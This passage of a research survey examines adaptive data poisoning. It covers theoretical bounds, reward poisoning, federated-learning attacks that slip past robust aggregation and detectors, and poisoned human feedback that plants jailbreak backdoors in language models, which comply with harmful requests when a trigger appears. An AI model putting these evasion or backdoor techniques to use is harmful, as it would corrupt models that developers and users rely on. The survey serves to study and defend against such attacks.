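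Counting the sets can greatly overstate the danger, because a family can be infinite and still give the attacker few options. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) identified the quantity that determines whether sampling is safe. In the static case, which the paper treats first, this quantity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of items that the family can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way. For sets of the form "at most x", the VC dimension is 1, because a set can either contain or leave out a single number such as 8, but no set can contain 12 and leave out 8.

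The Littlestone dimension replaces this fixed group of items with a sequence chosen during a game. One player names an item, another answers "in" or "out", and the first player uses the answers so far to choose the next item. The dimension is the largest number of rounds the first player can plan so that, whatever the answers, some set in the family agrees with all of them. The plan can be drawn as a tree that branches at every answer, and the dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind.

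The bisection attack follows one path through such a tree. If "kept" means "in" and "dropped" means "out", the set "at most 10" matches all four decisions in the example. Some cut-off would have matched the four decisions whichever way they had gone. The Littlestone dimension of cut-offs on the whole numbers from 1 to 15 is therefore 4, and it rises by about one each time the range doubles. It is 32 for 32-bit numbers and infinite for real numbers. The VC dimension is 1 in all these cases.

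Alon and colleagues prove that a sample of fixed size can represent an attacker's stream of any length exactly when the Littlestone dimension, L, is finite. The size needed is at most

k = O((L + log(1/δ))/ε²)

In the static case, the formula is the same with the VC dimension in place of L. Watching therefore helps an attacker greatly against families where L is much larger than the VC dimension, and hardly at all where the two are close. They are of similar size for the family of straight lines in a plane, where the question is what share of the points lies on each line. When L is infinite, keeping more items doesn't solve the problem unless the learner keeps a fixed share of the whole stream.

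A deployed learner may need a representative sample at every moment rather than only at the end. With reservoir sampling, this adds only a term proportional to log log n to the numerator of Alon and colleagues' formula, where n is the number of items in the stream. For a billion items, log log n is about 3, using natural logarithms.

These guarantees limit only the additional distortion that an attacker can cause by watching the sampling. They don't protect a learner from poison in the usual sense, because the attacker writes the stream, and a representative sample of a poisoned stream contains about the same proportion of poison as the stream itself.

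### Seeing what the learner has learned

Zhang, Ma and colleagues study a learner that improves by trial and error. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + u + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the true reward, u is the amount the attacker adds to it, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value but explores at random with probability ε. The attacker can change the reward by at most Δ per step and wants the learner to adopt certain actions in certain target states.

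The adaptive attacker sees the table before choosing u. The non-adaptive attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This makes the non-adaptive attacker slightly stronger than a static one, who would have to choose the poisoned data in advance rather than a rule for producing them.

If Δ is small enough, watching cannot help the attacker. Changing every reward by at most Δ moves the values in the table by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. The attacker can lower the value of the best action and raise that of another, so the learner is safe if the true gap between them is more than twice this amount in every state. With γ at 0.9 and a smallest gap of 1, the learner eventually finds the right policy against any attacker limited to changes below 0.05.

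Above such limits, the attacker's difficulty is getting the learner to the target states. An attacker using a fixed rule has to wait for the learner to reach them by chance. Suppose a learner on a line prefers to go right and explores 10% of the time, choosing left or right at random when it does. It has a 5% chance of stepping left, and about a 1 in 3 million chance of doing so five times in a row. An adaptive attacker can see which way the learner currently prefers to go and use rewards to lead it to a target state. Once the learner has adopted the desired action there, the attacker leads it to the next target without undoing what it learned at the first.

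Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that under this attack, the expected number of steps at which the learner's table does not yet match the target policy is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + (|A|/(1 − ε)) × (|A|/ε)ᵏ × D

where k is the number of target states, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the maximum length of an episode. D is the longest expected journey between any two states when the learner takes the best route but still explores at random. In grid-like worlds, D grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The total is then polynomial in |S|, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of |S|, if episodes are not too long and there are few target states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20, so k can grow only in proportion to log |S|. The attacker must also be free to make changes as large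 as the method demands.

For the non-adaptive attacker, the corresponding figure is exponential in |S|, but it is an upper bound on the time one particular fixed rule takes and doesn't prove that every fixed rule needs that long. The experiments make the contrast more convincing. On chains of 3 to 12 states, with large changes allowed, the time taken by the best fixed rule that a search could find grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time taken by the adaptive attacks grew in proportion to it.

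On a chain of five states, the fixed rule left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps, compared with 30 for the adaptive attack. These figures overstate the value of watching, because the adaptive attack could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed rule by only 0.2. But larger changes improved the best fixed rules only a little, so most of the gap probably comes from watching. When both attackers could change rewards by only 0.1, the adaptive one did no better, so watching the learner helped only an attacker that could change rewards enough to use what it saw.

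### Attackers who know only the past

An attacker can mount a strong attack without seeing all the data or having direct access to the model. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) study a stream of training examples in which the attacker gets control of each one with probability p. The attacker knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, and may substitute only correctly labelled examples. For each possible substitute, the attacker estimates how likely the learner is to fail in the end, averaging over the examples that might still arrive.

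Suppose a deterministic learner, which makes no random choices, misclassifies a certain test item after a fraction μ of all random training sets. The attack can raise this fraction to almost

μ/(1 − p + pμ)

or higher. An error rate of 10% becomes about 11% if the attacker controls 10% of the examples, and about 18% if they control half.

For learners in general, the guaranteed increase is roughly p times the variance of the error across training sets, or somewhat more. The calculation first averages the error over the learner's own random choices. If a learner always fails on 10% of training sets and never on the rest, the variance is 0.09. If every training set instead gives a 10% chance of failure that depends only on the learner's random choices, the variance is zero and the theorem guarantees no increase.

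Mahloujifar and colleagues also study the attacker's effect on overall accuracy. If some available model would make no errors, learning from enough data remains possible for any p below 1, because the attacker can use only correct labels and some of the original examples always get through. They then let the attacker choose which examples to replace, up to a share p of the total. Learning remains possible if the attacker must choose before seeing each example. It can become impossible if the attacker sees each example before choosing, because the attacker can then remove the rare ones that the learner needs most.

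Choosing when to tamper also lets an attacker force a particular outcome by changing far fewer examples. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that an attacker who knows only the past can make a failure almost certain by changing about √m of m training examples. The attack works against any deterministic learner, provided the failure had some fixed chance of happening without it, even 1 in 1,000. For a million examples, √m is 1,000, or 0.1% of the data, although the constant that multiplies it may be large. In earlier proofs with a similar number of changes, the attacker needed the entire training sequence in advance and unlimited computing time.

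Coin flips again show where the square root comes from. Suppose a learner fails if at least 5,100 of 10,000 fair flips are heads, which happens about 2% of the time. The number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who turns one or two hundred tails into heads can make failure almost certain. An attacker who could not see the flips would need only about twice as many changes, since about half of the chosen flips would already be heads. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody do not compare their attacker with a static one, so their theorem shows how little poison can be enough, not how much watching helps.

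### How far hidden randomness explains the pattern

Many of these results fit the principle that watching is of limited use against random choices that the learner makes after the attacker has acted and then keeps hidden. In Blanc and Valiant's theorem, the learner selects its training items after the attacker has finished. In Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's game, the learner also makes each random decision after the attacker submits the item, but reveals it before the next one. If the learner kept its decisions secret until the end, the attacker could not use bisection and the static bound would apply. For cut-offs on 32-bit numbers, this would reduce the relevant dimension from 32 to 1.

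The principle also explains why Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack does not work directly against a learner that selects its data at random. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 of a million examples and the learner trains on a hidden random selection of 1,000, the selection contains one corrupted example on average. The drawback is that the learner gives up most of its data.

A deterministic algorithm is also safe from watching if it works on every possible stream because, as Ben-Eliezer and Yogev point out, an attacker could predict all its behaviour without observing it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's deterministic learners are vulnerable because they work on most random data sets but not all of them.

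Hidden randomness can also fail completely. Lechner and colleagues construct an attacker that defeats every learner, including those that choose at random, because the corrupted samples no longer contain the information the learner needs. Random selection also doesn't remove poison that works without the attacker watching the training, because a random tenth of a data set contains, on average, the same share of poisoned items as the whole.

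The reinforcement learner is a harder case for the principle because its future exploration is random and hidden from the attacker. Watching still helps, because the table records the effects of everything so far and determines which experiences the learner seeks next. The weights of a neural network trained on a stream also carry forward the effects of earlier data and random choices, and each released checkpoint reveals something about those effects. None of these theorems measures how much an attacker could gain from a series of checkpoints.

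## Experiments on neural networks trained from streams and by many participants

In experiments on neural networks, the attacker can react to successive models, a setting the theorems do not cover. Most of these experiments compare two attackers who can both see the model, one of whom plans further ahead, so they measure the benefit of patience and planning better than the benefit of watching the model.

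### A quiet phase and a sudden collapse

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker altered the next 1,000 updates. Accuracy hardly changed, ending at 82.09%. After one more update, on a batch of ordinary photographs, accuracy fell to 27.66%.

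A small update changes a model's error on test images by roughly

change in error ≈ −β × (g_test · g_batch)

where β is the learning rate, g_test is the gradient of the error on the test images and g_batch is the gradient on the batch that the model is learning from. The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. They normally do, because a change that helps with one set of photographs tends to help with another. The attacker looks for weights at which the product is strongly negative for one particular batch, the trigger batch. Learning from that batch then makes the model worse at classifying everything else.

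The attacker cannot set the weights directly but can steer them there by making each update follow

g_clean + λ × (gradient of g_test · g_trigger)

The model moves against the gradient it receives, so the first term keeps reducing the ordinary error, which hides the attack, while the second pushes the product towards negative values. The constant λ, 0.02 in the main experiment, sets the balance between them. The attacker recalculates both terms from the current weights at every step.

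A monitor that compares accuracy before and after each update would show nothing unusual for 1,000 steps, then a loss of 54 points in a single step. By then the damaged model may already be in use. Testing each update on a copy before adopting it would prevent the collapse, but the model would still be sensitive to the trigger batch. The checkpoint from just before the collapse, which a developer would naturally restore, would be sensitive to it too. To remove the attack, the developer would have to go back to before the quiet phase began, and accuracy records would give little sign of when that was.

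The experiment simulated federated learning with a very powerful attacker, who could rewrite every update during the quiet phase, about 5% of all the updates in training. The largest drops in accuracy also depended on raising the training algorithm's momentum setting from 0.9 to 1.1, which someone who supplies only data could not do. When the attacker could only make small changes to the training photographs, the final batch lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points. When the attacker could change only a tenth of the photographs in each batch, the drop was about 2 to 6 points.

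Limiting the size of each update helped too. Under the strictest limit Pang and colleagues tried, the same attack left accuracy at 81%, but such limits slow learning.

For comparison, a greedy attacker who poisoned a single batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the accumulative attack as "significantly more destructive than traditional poisoning attacks", but this compares 1,000 altered updates with one. Both attackers could also see the model, and Pang and colleagues did not test how much of the effect would remain if the attacker could not watch the training.

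*Online AutoML* (2026) tested stream learners built from decision trees on network data from internet-connected devices. With training on corrupted examples as a defence, the best F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was still 0.904 under flipped labels and 0.933 under added noise at the highest poisoning rate. However, neither the flipped labels nor the random noise was adapted to the state of the model, so these scores don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

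### Making a model forget

A network that learns one task after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Some remedies penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. These methods usually keep little or no old data, so the developer cannot easily check whether the model can still do the old tasks. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) exploited this by poisoning the data for a new task to damage performance on one chosen earlier task. The attack worked against two standard methods of this kind on variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

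In *PACOL* (2023), Li and Ditzler found that flipping labels did much more damage to a model learning tasks in sequence than to one trained on all its data at once. The attacker slipped mislabelled examples of the old task into the data for later tasks, and even a small number caused serious forgetting. This attack requires examples of the old task, which a filter might detect among the new ones. They therefore designed a version that leaves the labels unchanged and adds no old data, and it was harder for data filters to detect than other attacks.

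In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker the model's current weights and the data from the latest task, but nothing from earlier tasks. By adding noise to the next task's data, the attacker could still make the model forget what it had learned before. This attacker looks at the model between tasks and fixes the poison for the whole of the next one. It therefore observes the model much less than Pang and colleagues assume, and is closer to an outsider who studies a released checkpoint before contributing to the next version.

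The frequency of attacks also matters. Hu and Duan prove that, given limits on the noise in the data, a trainer who checks each task against others can still reach the right answer if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total, rather than staying a fixed share of it. An attacker therefore has to keep attacking, which gives an overseer more chances to notice.

Attackers do not need to watch the model when they target image classifiers that adapt while in use, for instance to a new camera or to bad weather. Many of these classifiers rescale their internal signals using the average and spread of the current batch, so one person's picture can affect how the model processes everyone else's. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) therefore measures an attack by counting only errors on pictures that were not poisoned.

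In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, the attacker prepares poisoned images on a substitute model and cannot choose where they fall in the stream. Accuracy still declined as poisoned images accumulated, even when the model had first adapted to clean ones. *MedBN* (2024) found that earlier defences against such attacks had limited effect. It proposes replacing the batch average with the median, which a few extreme images move much less.

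### From one large update to many small ones

In basic federated learning the server averages the participants' updates, so a participant who sends a large enough update can decide the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this in an early backdoor attack called model replacement. Suppose the server averages ten updates. The attacker trains a copy of the current model to contain a backdoor, subtracts the current model's weights from the copy's, multiplies the difference by ten, and sends that as its update. Averaging divides it by ten, so the new shared model ends up close to the attacker's copy if the honest updates are small. The attacker has to see the current weights to calculate the difference.

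A server can easily limit such a large update. It can shrink any update above a certain length, which researchers call norm bounding, or replace the average with a rule that ignores extreme values, such as taking the median for each weight.

Baruch and colleagues found a way around these rules in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) by making small changes instead. For each weight, the attacker estimates the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest updates, and every dishonest participant sends

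μ + zσ

where z is small enough for the result to look like an honest update. Honest updates vary because each participant trains on different data, and the attacker hides inside that variation.

The median does not solve the problem, as a calculation made for this text shows. Suppose honest values for a weight follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fifth of the participants all send a value 0.5σ above the honest average. The median then shifts up by about 0.32σ. No single value looks suspicious, but the shift is the same in every round. As training approaches a good model, the true gradient shrinks while the variation between participants remains. Once the true gradient is smaller than 0.32σ, the shift can cancel it, and training stops improving the model.

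### Why the server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every rule that treats each round separately. If δ is the share of dishonest participants, σ² the variance of the honest gradients and μ now the curvature of the function that the model is minimising, there are problems on which any such rule leaves an error of at least the order of

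δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. The proof covers any method whose result would be the same if the participants swapped names in every round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean (which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight) and Krum (which picks the update closest to most of the others).

Their remedy is for each participant to send a running average of their own gradients, called momentum:

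m = (1 − β)g + βm_previous

Here g is the latest gradient and β now sets how much of the past to keep. Random variation partly cancels out in this average, but a constant push does not. With β at 0.9, the standard deviation of the honest values falls to about 23% of its original size if the true gradient changes slowly. In the example above, the most that the dishonest fifth can move the median falls from 0.32σ to about 0.07σ. Sending values further out would not move the median any more and would make them easier to see.

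Averaging over time has to happen before the server combines the updates, because averaging the combined results afterwards would preserve the bias the attackers have introduced. Karimireddy and colleagues pair momentum with centred clipping, in which the server starts from the previous round's result, pulls in any update that is too far from it, and averages the results. They prove that with momentum the error shrinks towards zero as training continues.

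Experiments on CIFAR-10 used 25 participants, of whom 5 were dishonest in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping performed best overall. Some of the older rules failed even without an attacker. When each digit in the training data was half as common as the one before, models trained with median-based rules learned to recognise only the two most common digits, because the rules treated updates about the others as outliers.

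The protection depends on knowing which participant sent each gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method can guarantee success if the dishonest participants can change every round, and they suggest registering participants in advance. Even with registration, momentum suits a few dozen hospitals better than millions of phones, since a phone that takes part only once has no past gradients to average.

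Momentum is also designed to expose a steady push, but the adaptive attacker in the worked example of an estimated average did not push steadily. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that an attacker can exploit the server's memory as well. The server sends its combined momentum to the participants, which tells them the reference point for centred clipping. The paper's new attack places its poison relative to that point to get past the clipping. Watching training helps the attacker here because the reference point changes in every round.

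### Planning across rounds

In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022), Li, Sun and Zheng used reinforcement learning to find an attack. The attackers begin by behaving honestly and comparing successive versions of the shared model. They work out the average gradient from the difference between two versions, then search for artificial images that would produce a similar gradient. They use these images to build a simulator of the whole system and train an attack policy in it while the real training continues. A real round can take minutes while participants respond, so the attackers have time to simulate many rounds.

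A policy that set every weight individually would be too hard to learn. The policy therefore takes as input only the weights of the last hidden layer and the number of attackers selected in the current round, and it outputs three numbers. These set how far to search for a harmful update, how closely to imitate honest updates, and how large to make the result.

The main tests used 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest, with the server selecting 10 per round. When the server used Krum, the learned attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to about 10%, no better than guessing. When the server used a median combined with clipping, the attack reduced accuracy to about 50%. The rival attacks had the same number of dishonest participants, and two of these attacks also had access to honest participants' updates, but they were optimized only for the current round. After the server happened to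 select five dishonest participants in one round, accuracy fell under all the attacks, but it recovered quickly under the rivals and stayed low under the learned attack.

The budgets were equal, but the comparison again measures the effect of planning rather than of watching the model train. The attackers also knew the server's aggregation rule and settings. The learned attack worked with 8 dishonest participants out of 100 but caused no significant damage with 7. Li and colleagues did not test it against defences with a memory, though they expected that it could learn to defeat them.

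*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) later applied the approach to backdoors, aiming to make them last longer under defences. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) trained a defence against simulated learned attackers, using reinforcement learning to tune several simple protections together.

Adapting to the model in every round can weaken an attack. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, examined an attack that recalculates the most damaging update each round. Late in training, more than 40% of the entries in its updates changed sign from one round to the next, and each update therefore undid much of the damage from the round before.

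Their own attack randomly chooses a direction for each weight at the start, either an increase or a decrease, and never changes it. The attacker adapts only the strength, based on how the shared model has changed over the last 50 rounds. If the server had been filtering out the poison, only about half of the weights would have moved in the chosen direction by chance. If clearly more than half have, the attack is getting through, and the attacker keeps the same strength relative to the latest change in the model. Otherwise, the attacker reduces it by 30%.

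The table gives the share of handwritten digits that the final model misclassified. Random guessing would misclassify 90%. Every attack used one fake participant for every five genuine ones.

| How the server combines updates | No attack | Recalculates each round, sees honest updates | Pulls towards a random model, sees only the shared model | Keeps one direction and adapts its strength, sees only the shared model |
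|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2% | 14% | 90% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 2% | 6% | 3% | 75% |
| Median | 5% | 8% | 9% | 86% |
| Trimmed mean | 2% | 6% | 11% | 89% |
| Norm bounding | 2% | 5% | 31% | 90% |

The attacker with the most information did the least damage in most of these cases. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as on a data set of customer purchases with the trimmed mean, where the attack that recalculates each round produced 70% error and the consistent attack produced 54%.

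Xie and colleagues also report that large updates in a constant direction did worse when the attacker did not adjust their size, because defences filtered them out. This is nearly a direct test of whether watching the model helps an attacker on an equal budget, although a moderate fixed size would be a fairer comparison than a large one. The result suggests that feedback helps most by showing the attacker how much a defence will let through.

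FLDetector, one of the defences tested, flags participants whose updates are inconsistent over time, and the new attack evades it by keeping its updates consistent. A defence that flagged too much consistency also failed once the attacker flipped a small random part of the direction in each round. The eight main defences did not include participant momentum, which should work better against this attack because it exposes a constant push.

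### How many participants an attacker could control

All these attacks require the attacker to control a substantial share of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that this requirement makes the attacks unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million devices. An attacker who could do that could make money more easily through bank or advertising fraud.

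They estimate that an attacker could corrupt the data on at most about 0.1% of devices. Taking over a device's software is harder, and they put that limit at about 0.01%, but it lets the attacker see the shared model and send any update. Corrupting the data does not reveal the model, so an attacker who wants to see it can control only about a tenth as many devices.

With plain averaging, attackers who directly controlled devices did more harm than those who only poisoned data, even with fewer devices. On CIFAR-10, poisoned data on 0.1% of devices reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, while direct control of 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. On the purchase data, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with poisoned data and to 76.4% with direct control. This is the closest that Shejwalkar and colleagues come to comparing static and adaptive attackers, but it does not isolate the effect of watching the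 model, because attackers with direct control could also send updates that no real data would produce, including extremely large ones.

Simple defences removed most of the harm. With norm bounding or more elaborate rules, none of the attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one point at these realistic shares. To check whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed, Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices under the attacker's full control. Accuracy was unaffected under two of the rules and fell by less than five points under norm bounding.

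Random selection explains much of this. If the server picks 50 devices per round and the attacker controls 0.01% of all devices, the attacker takes part in about one round in 200 and receives the current model only then. But real systems can select as many as 5,000 devices per round, which would let the attacker see the model in about four rounds out of ten. Each of the attacker's updates would count for much less, though, if the server limited the size of updates.

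These results cover attacks that aim to reduce general accuracy, not backdoors, and assume the provider can keep out fake devices. Xie and colleagues dispute this assumption, arguing that an attacker could simulate many phones on a laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts their realistic settings and tries to design a stronger attack within them.

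In the most recent test, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues repeated six earlier backdoor attacks, including model replacement, on image, text and tabular data. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server selected 10 participants at random in each round. The attackers could not enlarge their updates. Participants also differed in their data, computing power and connections.

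The results here depended heavily on the data, whereas under idealised conditions several of the attacks had seemed to work almost everywhere. Model replacement was largely ineffective on purchase records and weak on hospital records, although another attack still worked well on the hospital records. Several attacks remained effective on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding more malicious participants did not always help, and one attack succeeded on the purchase data only at a level that also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. The success rate often varied widely between rounds, so Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of training instead of reporting only the final round.

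They point out that a given malicious participant has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in five consecutive rounds. This understates what a group can do. With 10 malicious participants out of 100, at least one would take part and receive the current model in about two-thirds of rounds, compared with a tenth of rounds if there were only one. Chen and colleagues also allow malicious participants to share what they have seen.

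Their tests used plain averaging with no defence against poisoning, because that is what most available software provides. They surveyed nine industry platforms for federated learning, and seven listed no such defence. The reassuring results of Shejwalkar and colleagues depend partly on simple protections that many developers would have to add themselves.

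## Experiments on language models trained from human feedback

Unlike the attackers in the federated experiments, someone who rates a chatbot's answers does not receive the model's weights and cannot send back any update they like. The table shows how one rating moves through a feedback pipeline.

| Step | What an ordinary user can do |
|---|---|
| The user sends a prompt | Write anything |
| The model writes an answer | Influence the answer through the prompt, but not write it |
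| The user rates the answer | Choose the rating |
| The provider selects feedback and mixes it with other data | Nothing |
| The provider retrains the model | Nothing, usually without knowing when it happens |
| The provider releases a new checkpoint | Question it and see what has changed |

Experiments have shown that false feedback can change a language model. But the attackers in these experiments prepare everything before training starts, so they don't adjust their attacks based on how the model responds during training.

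Some outsiders have more control over the training data than a user does. A paid annotator chooses between answers, and a company that sells preference data could write the prompts, the answers and the labels. Two 2023 papers studied static attackers who poison this kind of data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, the attacker is an annotator who wants the model to obey any harmful request that contains a secret trigger. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations corrupted the reward model. The backdoor usually didn't survive the next stage, in which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model to score well with the reward model. Surviving that stage required poisoning a larger share of the annotations, which the paper describes as probably impractical. Wang (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, reversed selected rankings to make a model write longer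 answers, which cost more to produce, without weakening its safety training.

### False ratings from an ordinary user

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who could only write prompts and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In their main experiments, they used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary preference data from a public collection. The attacker promoted descriptions of invented animals, fake financial news, or code that skips a security check on web connections.

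To find an upper limit, the researchers first let the attacker write false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

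For an ordinary user, the attack works best with prompts that make the true and false answers about equally likely. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. Approving that answer pushes the model towards it with a strength roughly proportional to 1 − p, since there is little left to gain once p is high. The attacker gets a false answer to approve in a fraction p of conversations, so the average push per conversation is proportional to

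p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half and only about a third as large when p is 90%. In practice, the prompts produced the false answer 47% of the time in Qwen 2.5-7B, 68% in Zephyr, and 43% in GPT-5, which Hillel and colleagues tested at this step but did not retrain.

After training on the ordinary user's ratings, Zephyr gave these results:

| What the attacker promoted | Two-option questions | Open questions |
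|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | False answers rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts included the target question | No effect except with far more poison |
| Fake financial news | False answers rose from 34% to 81% | No effect except with far more poison |
| Insecure code | Insecure answers rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The 51% result is less alarming than it looks, because a model guessing between two options would be wrong half the time. The attack may have made the model uncertain without making it favor the false answer. The results on open-ended questions are consistent with this. When asked about invented animals and fake news, the model went back to its original answers with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the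 time.

Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. The attack was weaker under DPO, where the reported effects were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call these effects comparable to KTO, but the figures are far below the 51% and 65% in the table.

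These experiments used simulated user logs and a static attacker, one that did not adapt during training. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that experiments on open models cannot test.

### Whether honest feedback drowns out the poison

The fake-news experiment gives little reason to expect that thousands of honest ratings will outweigh a few hundred false ones. The effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when 10,000 clean examples accompanied them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest feedback on other subjects does little to counteract them.

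Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, both when a model first learns from text and in fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, while poisoned examples taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attacker in these experiments wrote whole examples, so the counts do not apply to a user who can only rate responses.

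In another experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Putting many poisoned items in the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the poison, and a crowded batch uses up many items in a single step. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison was spread through training.

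These attackers were static too. Souly and colleagues defend their decision to publish by pointing out that the attacker "chooses the poisoned samples first", after which the defender can inspect the data and the model. This argument is weaker when a model is repeatedly retrained on user feedback, because the attacker can choose new poisoned samples after every release.

### How many false preferences force a chosen policy

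*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many false preference pairs an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen policy, meaning a chosen probability for each possible answer to each prompt. The models are much simpler than neural networks and score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. The attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and can construct a pair with any difference in features. Despite this knowledge, the attacker is static, because it adds all the poison before training.

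If there is no clean data and the learner uses DPO, the number of pairs needed is about

(λ/0.28) × (distance from the reference policy to the target)²

ignoring rounding and the error the attacker will tolerate. Distance here means distance between the two policies' weights, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. A target twice as far away takes four times as many false pairs.

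With clean data, the upper bounds grow in proportion to the size of the clean data set. For RLHF on single-answer tasks, one of them is about seven false pairs for every genuine one if the target reward's weights have length 1. An upper bound gives a number of false pairs that is enough for an attack, but a cleverer attack might need fewer. The upper bounds therefore don't show that an attacker needs more poison as the data set grows, although Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) cite this work as showing that in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The lower bound for DPO applies to every attack, but it weakens as clean data are added and eventually rules nothing out. The theory is therefore consistent with the experiments in which extra clean data gave little protection.

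Yang, Xu and Lai studied an attacker who reverses labels in an existing data set instead of adding pairs. Their main result also bears on the value of watching. Let d be the gap that DPO tries to widen, r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer). A correctly labelled pair pulls the model in the right direction with a strength proportional to

σ(−βd)

A pair with its original label pulls on the model with strength σ(−βd), which starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Reversing the label removes this pull and adds one in the opposite direction with strength 1 − σ(−βd). The two strengths always sum to 1, so if the features are fixed, a reversal changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who knows the data can then work out the best reversals in advance and would gain nothing by watching the weights.

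In a neural network, the direction of the pull also changes during training, so the effect of a reversal depends on the model's current state. The result does not show how much an attacker could gain from knowing that state.

Even in the simple case, finding the smallest set of reversals is a hard combinatorial problem, and Yang, Xu and Lai give two approximate methods for it. In a test with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, they defined the target policy by reversing seven labels, and both methods recovered all seven. The resulting policy was at a distance of 0.012 from the target, compared with 0.224 for the policy learned from clean data. A solution was certain to exist because they built the target from known reversals, but there may be none for an arbitrary target.

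They also prove that one reversal can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so an attacker whose goal requires a total shift of G needs at least G/(2β) reversals. For example, if β is 0.1 and G is 10, an attack needs at least 50 reversals to reach its goal exactly.

### Poison at more than one stage

Developers usually train a chatbot first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages with the same trigger in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in the first stage made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A clean second stage, with either DPO or PPO, brought that rate close to zero.

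With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs also had almost no effect on its own. When the first stage was poisoned too, it brought the backdoor back in the larger models but not in the smallest. The clean second stage had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

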